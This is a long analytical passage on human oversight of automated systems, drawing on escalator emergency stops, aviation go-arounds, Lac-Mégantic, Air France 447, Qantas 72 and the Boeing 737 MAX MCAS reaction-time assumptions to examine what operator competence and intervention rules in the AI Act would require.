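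The same escalator trapped a woman's clothing on 31 July, the date given in Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026). This time the rider ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and the trapped woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez estimates the delay at about two minutes, which would still be dangerous for someone who could not breathe.

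The campaign may have helped, but two incidents are not enough to show that it did. In July, a rider was directly ahead of the woman on the same escalator, while in February many of the people who passed were on the stairs. People in Boston had also learned from news coverage of the death how dangerous an escalator can be.

Publicising a stop button also carries a risk, because an unnecessary stop can injure people. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. For ordinary halts, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that slowed them over as much as 60 inches, about 1.5 metres. An emergency stop has to be more abrupt, since that much extra movement could pull trapped clothing further in.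 No design can fully protect both the trapped person and everyone standing higher up, so it makes sense to publicise the button and punish misuse, as London's railway byelaws do with a fine.

### Go-arounds: trained people who carry on

The riders at Davis had no duty to watch the escalator. Airline pilots are trained and have explicit instructions, but they seldom use one of their most important stops.

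A pilot coming in to land must have the aircraft within set limits of speed, rate of descent and alignment with the runway by a certain height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. An approach outside those limits is *unstable*, and airline policy normally requires a *go-around*, in which the crew adds power, climbs away and tries again. At a typical descent of 700 feet a minute, 1,000 feet leaves about 86 seconds before touchdown and 500 feet about 43. That is not long, but the policy sets the limits in advance, so the crew only has to compare the instruments with them.

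Crews make the required go-around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Perez takes the figure from a 2017 report by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis for the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that studies aviation safety. If P_c measures failure to follow the policy, it is about 97 percent here, far above the 5 percent assumed for the waterworks. Nearly all unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, and some are only slightly outside the limits, so the 97 percent does not measure how many were about to end in an accident.

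Those safe landings are probably part of the problem. A pilot who continues and lands normally seems to have been right, which makes it easier to continue the next time. Surveys for the Foundation's project asked pilots about approaches they had continued and others they had abandoned. Those who continued tended to see less risk and to discuss the situation less with the other pilot. Many pilots and managers also considered the limits unrealistic, and managers did little about breaches. A pilot who goes around therefore follows the written rule but departs from what colleagues normally do.

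Pilots also have reasonable grounds to hesitate. A go-around uses fuel and time, and it carries its own risks because the crew has to change power, pitch, flaps and landing gear close to the ground, sometimes with other aircraft nearby. Afterwards they still have to fly and land the aircraft, as with the processes Bainbridge described that a crew can only stabilise. A bad landing may be much worse, but the pilot has less than a minute and a half to weigh a guaranteed inconvenience against an unlikely disaster.

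More training in how to go around would not solve this, because most of these pilots already know how. Perez reports that the industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A warning can make the breach obvious and give the other pilot a reason to speak up. It will do less if crews still think the limit is unrealistic, because they will hear the warning mainly as a nuisance. An airline would do better to set limits that its pilots accept, and then count how often they comply.

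### Lac-Mégantic: a shutdown that released a train

On current London trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This is sensible, but passengers need to know about it. When a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station in 2013, passengers used the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez observes that the alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers that anyone had received it.

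At Lac-Mégantic in Quebec the same year, people stopped a machine promptly and according to their instructions, and the stop led to a disaster. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, just over seven miles uphill from the town. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the engineer had tested the hand brakes with the locomotive's air brakes still on, which gave the false impression that the hand brakes were enough.

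Later that night, the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as the railway's instructions directed. This put out the fire, but no other locomotive was running, and air began to leak from the brakes. Just before one in the morning, the hand brakes could no longer hold the train, and it rolled down towards Lac-Mégantic. At about 1:15 it derailed in the town centre. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

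Shutting down a burning engine is the obvious response, and the firefighters had no reason to know how much the train depended on the locomotive's air brakes to stay on the hill. They were competent to put out the fire but not to secure the train. Someone who understood the problem would probably have had enough time to start another locomotive or set more hand brakes, but the loss of air set off no alarm for anyone who could act on it.

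The train at Nantes needed power to stay safe, whereas engineers often design industrial equipment so that a loss of power moves it towards a safe state. Process plants commonly use this principle in automatic shutdown systems, although some processes still need a staged shutdown. Clause (e) of Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state", and the locomotive met a narrow definition of that, with its engine off and the fire out. The Machinery Regulation's warning against "additional risks" describes the danger better, though a designer would still have had to think about the slope and the hand brakes.

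Regulators afterwards concentrated on how railways secure a train once it has stopped. Transport Canada ordered railways to keep unauthorised people out of unattended controlling locomotives and to remove their reversers, the handles that set the train's direction. It also banned them from leaving a locomotive coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track. The US railroad regulator issued a similar emergency order. Someone has to keep checking that a parked oil train is secure for as long as it stands on a slope.

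### Interrupting for a while instead of stopping

If people avoid a full stop because of its consequences, a designer could offer them a milder option. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people tend to leave an automated process running because an emergency stop can mean an expensive interruption and a slow restart. Some find workarounds instead, which may be unsafe or even illegal.

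Herrmann's main example is the brake assistant in lorries, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake when the driver does not want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off and forget to switch it back on, which leaves them without protection for the rest of the journey. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time while the system stays active in the background. The assistant then comes back on and signals that it has done so.

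Other interventions require more of the user. Herrmann ranks them in six levels by how much planning they need, from a simple pause to changes that affect several connected processes. At the waterworks, an operator might pause the automatic dosing, run the pump by hand until a laboratory result arrives, or lower the maximum dose for an hour. The more elaborate choices take longer to work out, which adds to the time required. In the typical case, 11 of the 12 minutes have already passed, so an operator facing a real overdose should close the outlet valve and leave the fine adjustments for later.

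It is plausible that people hesitate to stop a process when restarting it is difficult, but Herrmann argues for this without measuring it, and the six levels also come from theory. The claim fits go-arounds fairly well, since a crew that goes around has to fly the whole approach again. It does not explain Davis station, where the passers-by would not have had to restart anything. A useful experiment would give operators the same faults with an easy restart and a difficult one, and compare how often and how early they stop the process.

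Temporary intervention works best when the automation is working properly but doesn't suit the moment, as when a self-parking car should wait for a group of children to pass. It is riskier when the automation itself is faulty, because control would return to the faulty system when the timer ran out. By contrast, the machinery rules keep an emergency stop in force until someone deliberately releases it, and even then the machine may not restart by itself. Herrmann also allows for a system that ends an intervention early if it might become dangerous. This could save a distracted lorry driver, but it would also let the automation overrule a person who had just decided not to trust it.

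A designer can provide both a temporary control for nuisances and an emergency stop that no timer can cancel. Herrmann would also have the system record each intervention, so that if drivers suspend the brake assistant at every motorway entrance, its maker knows it needs changing.

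## Two Airbus A330 emergencies: Air France 447 and Qantas 72

Few overseers are better prepared than airline pilots, who hold licences, practise emergencies in simulators and take regular checks. If a general requirement that overseers be competent is enough to ensure a good takeover anywhere, it should be enough in a cockpit.

Two Airbus A330s, Qantas 72 on 7 October 2008 and Air France 447 on 1 June 2009, were cruising on autopilot when their computers received false readings about the air outside and the autopilot disconnected. The Qantas crew landed about an hour later with many injured people on board. The Air France crew lost control in about a minute, and all 228 people on board died.

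### Air France 447, second by second

Search teams recovered the Air France flight recorders from the seabed in 2011. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The A330 measures its speed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that face into the oncoming air. In some high clouds, ice crystals collect inside a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The measured speed then drops sharply, usually for a minute or two, although the aircraft has not slowed down. Flight computers compare the three speeds and discard one that disagrees with the others. If the remaining two also diverge, the computers reject them too and change the *control law*, the set of rules that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law prevents a stall even if the pilot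 holds the stick fully back, but *alternate law* removes that protection and leaves the crew with only a stall warning.

A stall happens when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing, grows so large that the wing loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. When an A330 is cruising at Mach 0.8, or 80 percent of the speed of sound, a rise of only about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack is enough to set off the stall warning.

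Eight minutes before the trouble began, the captain of Air France 447 left the cockpit to rest. Two copilots stayed at the controls at 35,000 feet, one flying and the other monitoring. They had just turned slightly left, probably to avoid storm cells on the radar.

At 2:10:05 universal time, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying said "I have the controls", corrected a roll to the right and pulled the nose up. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and a stall warning sounded briefly, twice. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and then mentioned alternate law. Both remarks were correct. Meanwhile, the pilot flying was moving the stick left and right almost to its limits to level the wings, while still pulling back. The nose rose to 11 degrees, compared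 with about 2.5 in level cruise, and the aircraft climbed.

The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. After 31 seconds the left-hand display showed the true speed again, which was 223 knots. The climb had slowed the aircraft by about 50 knots.

At 46 seconds the stall warning came back and stayed on. The pilot flying selected full power and pulled the nose up again. The angle of attack, about 6 degrees when the warning began, reached 16 degrees near the top of the climb at 38,000 feet. By then all three speed displays showed 185 knots. The ice had gone, and for about the next 40 seconds the crew had working engines, correct speed readings and a loud warning that the aircraft was stalling.

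The captain returned after 97 seconds. Within moments the stall warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds, but the stall had deepened. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and at that angle the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the A330's system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switches off the stall warning. The designers chose this because the sensors need enough airflow to work and would otherwise cause false alarms.

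In a deep stall, however, the rule could make the warning sound when the pilot did the right thing. About half a minute after the warning stopped, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the stall warning started again. A pilot who trusted the warning would have concluded that pushing the nose down was a mistake.

At 2:13:32 the pilot flying said that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. About fifteen seconds later both copilots were moving their sticks at the same time. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with its nose still pointing 16 degrees up.

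The crew had little time, but that doesn't explain the outcome. According to experts cited in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a list of faults from the later criminal case, the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet. It fell through that height about 100 seconds after the first sign of trouble. The correct first response takes a few seconds. The pilot sets a known pitch and thrust, which keep the aircraft safe without any speed reading. In the nuclear method, this failure therefore counts under P_c rather than lateness.

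Several displays made it more tempting to climb, which was the wrong action. When a probe ices up on this type of aircraft, the indicated altitude also drops by about 300 feet, which may have given the pilot flying a reason to climb. The *flight director*, a pair of crossbars that show a pilot where to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. When it came back, it was in a mode that holds a rate of climb, first 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. The bars therefore indicated a climb during nearly all of the 54-second stall warning. Nobody knows whether the pilot flying followed them. No instrument displayed the angle of attack, and the screen that lists failures showed one consequence after another without identifying iced probes as the cause.

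The BEA noted that pilots also learn to treat overspeed, or flying too fast, as a severe danger, although modern airliners have largely lost the characteristics that made it so dangerous. A crew that mistook the noise and vibration of a stall for overspeed would raise the nose and reduce power, which may explain why the thrust levers were at idle two minutes into the emergency.

### What the pilots had practised

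All three pilots held valid licences and A330 ratings. The captain, aged 58, had 10,988 flying hours and the monitoring copilot had 6,547. The pilot flying, aged 32, had 2,936, with 807 of them on the A330. Long-haul pilots log many hours but get little practice handling the aircraft. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours and only 16 landings. The monitoring copilot had flown the outward leg to Rio to gain the recent experience his rating required.

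Each pilot had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season, the pilot flying only four months before the accident. But Airbus told crews to carry out the memorised actions if the fault affected safety, and to continue until the aircraft reached a safe altitude. That wording suits a failure soon after take-off, and a crew already at 35,000 feet could reasonably wonder whether it applied to them. Air France had also split the procedure in two. Crews who did not think they were in danger would go straight to the longer part, which had no reminder to switch off the automatic systems, including the flight director.

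Their stall training had a larger gap. The BEA lists no exercise in which either copilot recovered from a full stall at cruising altitude. The pilot flying had practised recognising the approach to a stall in 2004, on the smaller A320. Later courses for the A330 covered only the differences between the types. One such difference is the stall warning. Its threshold on the A320 is often fixed at a value suited to low altitudes, while on the A330 it changes with the Mach number. The captain had practised a stall at 33,000 feet on an older Airbus, but he returned to the cockpit only after Flight 447's stall had fully developed.

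Flying hours don't fill such a gap, because airliners in normal service almost never stall. In a Flight Safety Foundation article (2010), Dave Carbaugh, a chief pilot at Boeing, warned against relying on experience for this reason. He added that crews in a stall naturally keep pulling back on the controls.

### Qantas 72, where instinct was right

Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which calculate speed, altitude and attitude for other systems, began sending false spikes in its data. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of mostly spurious warnings. Two minutes later, false angle-of-attack data led the flight control computers to push the nose down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB. The upset injured at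 least 110 of the 303 passengers.

The ATSB (2009) described a second pitch-down on the same flight, which the crew also did not command. The pilots regained control both times. According to the ATSB's *Aviation Occurrence Investigation AO-2008-070 Final, A333 In-flight upset*, they first declared an urgency, then upgraded this to a distress call once they knew how many people were hurt. They diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

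The autopilot on Qantas 72 was already off when the nose dropped. On an A330, the autopilot is only the top layer of automation. Beneath it, flight control computers still turn the pilot's stick inputs into commands for the control surfaces, and on this flight those computers caused the harm. A law that requires a way to stop "the system" would have to specify which layer it covers.

Both aircraft were high enough to leave room for recovery, but the two crews faced very different tasks. The Qantas pilots had two minutes of warnings before the first pitch-down, so they already knew something was wrong with their instruments. The Air France pilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, and their own inputs used up much of the margin in that time. On the Qantas flight, two of the three reference units kept working normally, so the crew still had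 good data. On the Air France flight, ice disabled all the speed readings at once, and some came back before others.

The two crews also had to respond differently. Pilots pull back when an aircraft suddenly dives, and on the Qantas flight that was broadly the right direction. The Air France crew had to push the nose down while their aircraft was already falling, contrary to the flight director's bars and, later, despite an alarm that sounded when they lowered the nose. Qantas 72 shows that a qualified crew can take over from badly faulty automation, but not how either crew would have handled the other's emergency.

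### How many crews coped

Air France 447 is the best-known case of iced Pitot probes because it ended in disaster. The BEA examined similar earlier cases in which A330s and the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and those crews kept control. Air France pilots reported repeated incidents of this kind in 2008 and 2009, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris.

Any estimate of how often people fail at this takeover has to include the flights on which crews succeeded. If 20 crews lose their airspeed readings and 19 fly on safely, the accident files contain only the twentieth, and someone who reads only those files will think the task is close to impossible. Everyday corrections also leave little trace. A 2013 report on flight path management, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that pilots routinely correct automation. A pilot who spots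 a wrong altitude in the flight computer and changes it has prevented harm, but nobody opens an investigation. Proposals to remove the overseer because "human error" causes accidents usually leave out these safe takeovers and corrections.

The earlier successes show that ordinary crews could cope with the failure, but not that the next crew would. Earlier crews may have met thinner ice, calmer air or a shorter failure, and a crew that noticed little may have reported nothing. A run of good outcomes can also persuade a manufacturer that the fault is tolerable, much as uneventful landings persuade pilots that an unstable approach is safe.

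The BEA's human-factors group asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded in the same way. If so, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator have to change the training or the aircraft; if not, the remedy lies mainly with individual pilots. Experiments can help answer this question because researchers can present many pilots with the same fault and count how many respond in the same way.

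### Which skills automation erodes

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the most relevant experiment, which tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. Each flew with different amounts of automation and then dealt with instrument failures. A second pilot carried out instructions but gave no advice.

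The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with all the automatic aids, and in 7 of 48 without autopilot or flight director. Altitude errors of more than 300 feet occurred in 1 case with the aids and 5 without those two. None of these differences was statistically significant, although only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both aids off. Similarly, in a 1971 study, pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their instrument-scanning and control skills but lost much of their memory for procedures.

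The pilots' ability to think ahead of the aircraft had declined more. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the approach. They could still operate the old navigation equipment, so their difficulty was in keeping track of where they were and what came next.

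One of the failures closely resembled Air France 447. The researchers blocked the simulated air pressure system so that every speed display was wrong, and they disabled the alerts that would have warned the pilots. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the other half set it off 4 to 13 times.

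At the first warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, though only 5 added power. That counts against the idea that pilots generally pull back in a stall. The comparison with Air France 447 is limited because these pilots knew they were in an experiment. A 747 also shakes the control column, which is harder to ignore than the A330's spoken warning and cricket sound. In other ways their task was harder, because they had no colleague to point out the mistake and their false speed readings all agreed with one another, while those on the Air France flight visibly differed.

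Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight. With full automation, their thoughts were elsewhere 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test. The correlation was 0.76, so mind-wandering could account for about 58 percent of the variation between pilots. This is a strong correlation, but with only 16 pilots the estimate is imprecise, and it doesn't establish the cause. Years of inattentive monitoring may have worn down the skill, as Bainbridge would predict, or the weaker pilots may have been more distractible.

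Casner and colleagues also found that pilots who said their airline made them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better in any of the three failures. They suggest that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and that this practice does not prepare pilots for others. They draw on a 2013 experiment in which pilots had considerable difficulty applying procedures they had learned when an event surprised them.

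### Training for surprise

A licence check has to treat candidates alike, so examiners use standard scenarios and pilots know roughly what is coming. Landman (2018) warns that skills taught with predictable scenarios can be "brittle". In Landman's experiment, one group of pilots trained with predictable scenarios and another with scenarios that varied and came unannounced. The groups performed about equally in the control tests, but the group with unpredictable training did better in a situation the pilots did not expect. An ordinary check resembles the control tests, so it would have missed this difference. The experiment supports adding surprise to training, although a simulator can reproduce only part of the shock of a real emergency.

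Another approach is to give pilots safe actions to take before they understand the problem. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment with a scenario much like Air France 447, in which the Pitot system iced over in cruise, the automatic flight systems disconnected and a stall warning appeared briefly. Some crews first had a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in a fixed sequence: set the pitch to the horizon, set power to 80 percent, level the wings, analyse the fault and then choose a course of action. This postpones diagnosis until the aircraft is stable, but it works only if the fixed actions are safe for every fault that could have caused the alarm.

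For years, American stall training was counterproductive. Pilots practised the approach to a stall and tried to keep their altitude while recovering, which discouraged them from lowering the nose. Aviation Week's *Negative Stall Training* connects this to the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo in February 2009, four months before Air France 447. The captain pulled back when the stall warning sounded, consistent with the training's goal of level flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board then recommended that pilots practise fully developed stalls that come as a surprise and begin with the autopilot disconnecting. It also asked for simulators that behave more like the real aircraft.

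Congress turned the board's training recommendations into law. The FAA lists rules and guidance that followed on stalls, devices that automatically push the stick forward, and *upset recovery* (the return from an abnormal attitude to normal flight). US regulators also began to require manual-flying practice. In Europe, the BEA's 41 recommendations included changes to initial and recurrent training, simulators and the design of cockpit displays.

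The new stall exercises needed new simulators, because one that behaves wrongly beyond the stall could teach pilots the wrong movements. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, an FAA study, compared three new models in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. One matched flight-test data, the second combined calculation, wind-tunnel results and a test pilot's judgement, and the third only added a tendency to roll. Test pilots who had stalled the real aircraft tried the models first, followed by airline pilots. A regulator who wants overseers to practise rare failures may have to pay for similar research before training can begin.

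The rules are sensible, but nobody can yet measure their effect from accident figures with much confidence. Aviation Week counts 20 stall accidents in the United States between 1996 and 2008, four of them involving large jets. With so few accidents, a decline would take years to detect, and airlines changed equipment and procedures over the same period. The experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that how an exercise is run matters more than whether it appears in the training record.

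### How the French courts ruled

French judges spent years considering whether the Air France pilots alone were at fault. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent Airbus and Air France to trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

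On 21 May 2026 the appeal court reversed the acquittals, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It held that their negligence had indirectly but certainly contributed to the deaths, and it rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors had broken the chain of causation.

The court found that Air France had given its crews no training, or unsuitable training, for the situation they met. It also found that the airline had mishandled incident reports its pilots filed in 2008 and 2009, and so never turned the experience from earlier flights into usable instructions. Although the pilots of Air France 447 had valid training records, the court held the airline responsible for their lack of preparation.

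The court found that Airbus had been slow to pass on what it knew about the probes. Airbus had classed their failure as "major", when the next category up, "dangerous", would have allowed the European regulator to order changes to procedures and training. The court also held that a message on the failure screen within the first seconds, explaining the source of the fault, would have helped the crew react correctly.

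Another finding, that Airbus should have introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident, is less convincing as a cause. The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall, and pilots can start a procedure only when they know it applies. The clearer message and the better training would have had their effect earlier, when the crew went wrong.

Both companies are appealing the ruling to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus (2026) points out that the judgment contradicts the prosecutors' submissions and the 2019 dismissal of the case. The French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the ruling and argues in *Crash du vol AF447* that it was always unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible for the outcome. The union has an interest in defending pilots, but the BEA's evidence on displays and training supports much of its claim.

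### What "competence and training" would have to cover

The Air France crew would satisfy a literal reading of Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence and training. They had certificates, thousands of flight hours and a recent exercise on the fault they encountered. For the provision to cover this case, "necessary" would have to mean necessary for the failure the overseer may face, and the deployer would need evidence that the overseer can handle it.

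Such evidence would come from a test in realistic conditions. The overseer should not know whether a fault is coming, or which one. The system should be in the state it would be in during a real handover, with its protections gone and some displays wrong. The exercise should continue past the first warning, since neither Air France copilot had any recorded practice in recovering from a full stall at cruising altitude. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that deployers should test diagnosis more often than handling, because diagnostic skill fades sooner and everyday work doesn't reveal the loss.

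A crew's competence also depends on the aircraft's design. The BEA listed the conditions that must hold before anyone can count on a crew to respond correctly within the time that certification assumes. The signs of trouble must be strong enough to pull people away from what they are doing, and credible enough to be believed. The display should allow a quick first diagnosis. The crew must have rehearsed the immediate actions until they are automatic, and no other signal should suggest a different action. Most of these conditions depend on the manufacturer. The BEA held that where a display can't show what is wrong, specific training has to make up for it.

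A provider would therefore have to tell deployers which failures its system gives no warning of, and update them as new incidents come in. At the waterworks, one such failure might be a chlorine sensor that sticks at a normal reading while the pump adds too much chlorine. The water company could then add this fault to a simulator session without telling the operator, and see whether the operator finds it before the water reaches the outlet.

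## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed speed of pilots' reactions

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show the regulator what would happen if each system failed, and some of those arguments rely on the pilots to step in. For the 737 MAX, Boeing wrote down how it expected pilots to respond to a particular fault, which then occurred on three flights. One crew landed safely, but Lion Air 610 crashed off Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

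### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the regulations allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser (the tailplane) to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. MCAS operates only while a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

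A 737 pilot can raise or lower the nose in two ways. The first is to pull or push the column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser, and takes continuous effort. The second, which pilots call *trimming*, is to use switches on the control wheel to run an electric motor that tilts the whole stabiliser and relieves that effort. The stabiliser is more powerful than the elevators, so if it is far enough out of position, a pilot may be unable to hold the nose up by pulling the column.

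As first designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

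If that one sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but it would start again five seconds after they released them. Suppose MCAS added 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reversed only 2. After four rounds, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees out of position, although the pilot had responded every time. A Boeing engineer described this kind of build-up in an email in June 2016, but doubted that the issue was otherwise a safety problem. Participants in a meeting two days later saw no need for a redesign.

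Boeing had already built a version of the system for a US Air Force tanker that used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had limited power. The tanker's pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the controls, which most pilots would do anyway when the nose drops. MAX pilots had to recognise the fault and carry out a procedure.

### Where the four seconds came from

The procedure was for a *runaway stabiliser*, a known fault in which the trim motor runs by itself. The pilots hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic thrust, switch off the motor with two cut-out switches, and then trim by hand with a wheel. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reviewed Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise a false activation and could counter it with ordinary control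 movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It had also assumed that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised.

"Immediately" meant within four seconds, a figure that *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces to FAA guidance for test flights. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included the FAA and nine other aviation authorities. The guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Test pilots have to wait that long before they start to recover because they know which fault is coming. Manufacturers, however, seemed to treat this minimum delay for tests as the longest an airline pilot would take to respond correctly.

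The panel also set out the arithmetic for the MAX. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which a pilot should be able to overcome. At the same rate, the original 0.6-degree limit would have stopped the movement after about 2.2 seconds, before the assumed pilot had done anything. The 2.5-degree limit allowed it to continue for more than nine seconds. The redesign therefore made safety depend on the pilot's reaction time in a way that the first version had not.

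The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures, but it did find evidence against them. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of working airline pilots also measured times well beyond those in the guidance, even for events the pilots expected. The experiments on surprise described earlier are also evidence against the figures. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

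In November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about simulator trials of a runaway stabiliser during a steep test turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cut-out switch and judged the result "catastrophic", the worst of the four grades of failure. The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of the system would make pilots react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not. Six internal Boeing documents repeated the ten-second result between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the FAA, and the chief engineer of the MAX programme learned of the result only while preparing for an interview with the committee's staff.

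The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but the wording of the Boeing documents is not in dispute. The trial recorded only one slow response by one pilot, in a manoeuvre that airliners don't normally fly, and the stabiliser seems to have kept moving until the pilot stopped it. The trial cannot show how many airline crews would take ten seconds, or that a single burst of MCAS in an ordinary climb would be fatal.

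It does show why relying on a single typical figure was unsafe. Suppose the typical crew does respond in 4 seconds, but one in six needs more than 8. If response times follow a lognormal distribution, about 10 percent of crews would take more than 10 seconds. These values are invented, and Boeing would have needed real ones. By assuming that every crew would respond in 4 seconds, Boeing in effect set P_t, the chance of responding too late, to zero.

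The assumption about pilots also affected the hardware. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The committee notes that the design didn't need a second sensor at that grade. Boeing could have spent money on the sensors and relied less on the crew, but the assumed four-second response made that look unnecessary.

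### A test without the other alarms

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator, where its staff moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning beside them and the nose going down, and felt the column grow heavier. With nothing else wrong, these were fairly clear signs of a runaway stabiliser.

A failed angle-of-attack sensor does much more than activate MCAS, because other systems use the same readings. On all three flights it also set off the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. Other alerts showed that the speeds and altitudes on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The simulator tests included none of these warnings, because Boeing had studied the response to a false MCAS activation regardless of its cause. The NTSB's central finding was that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately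 account for the effect of several alerts at once. The finding also applied to the FAA, whose guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear directions on testing them against multiple alerts.

The other alarms also pointed to different problems. Pilots respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but MCAS was already lowering it too far. When airspeed readings disagree, pilots are meant to use the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The NTSB compared this with Air France 447, whose crew also met a series of messages that didn't identify the cause. Unlike the Air France crew, whose plane really had stalled, the MAX pilots had to work out that their stall warning was false.

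The MAX was supposed to alert pilots whenever its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. The alert would not have identified MCAS, but it would have shown the crew that one sensor was wrong, which might have made the other things they were seeing easier to explain.

Most pilots could not have made the connection to MCAS because they didn't know it existed. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the flight crew manual, arguing that it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The House committee found no evidence on whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign. In Boeing's documents, the milder grade for the runaway trials depended on pilots having trained to recognise the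 fault, so deleting MCAS from the manual removed part of the basis for the safety case.

The equivalent at the waterworks would be to time an operator who faces a single alarm for a faulty dosing pump, when a failed sensor might also set off false alarms for pressure and flow. The 5 minutes allowed for diagnosis would mean little unless the operators in the trial had faced all the alarms together.

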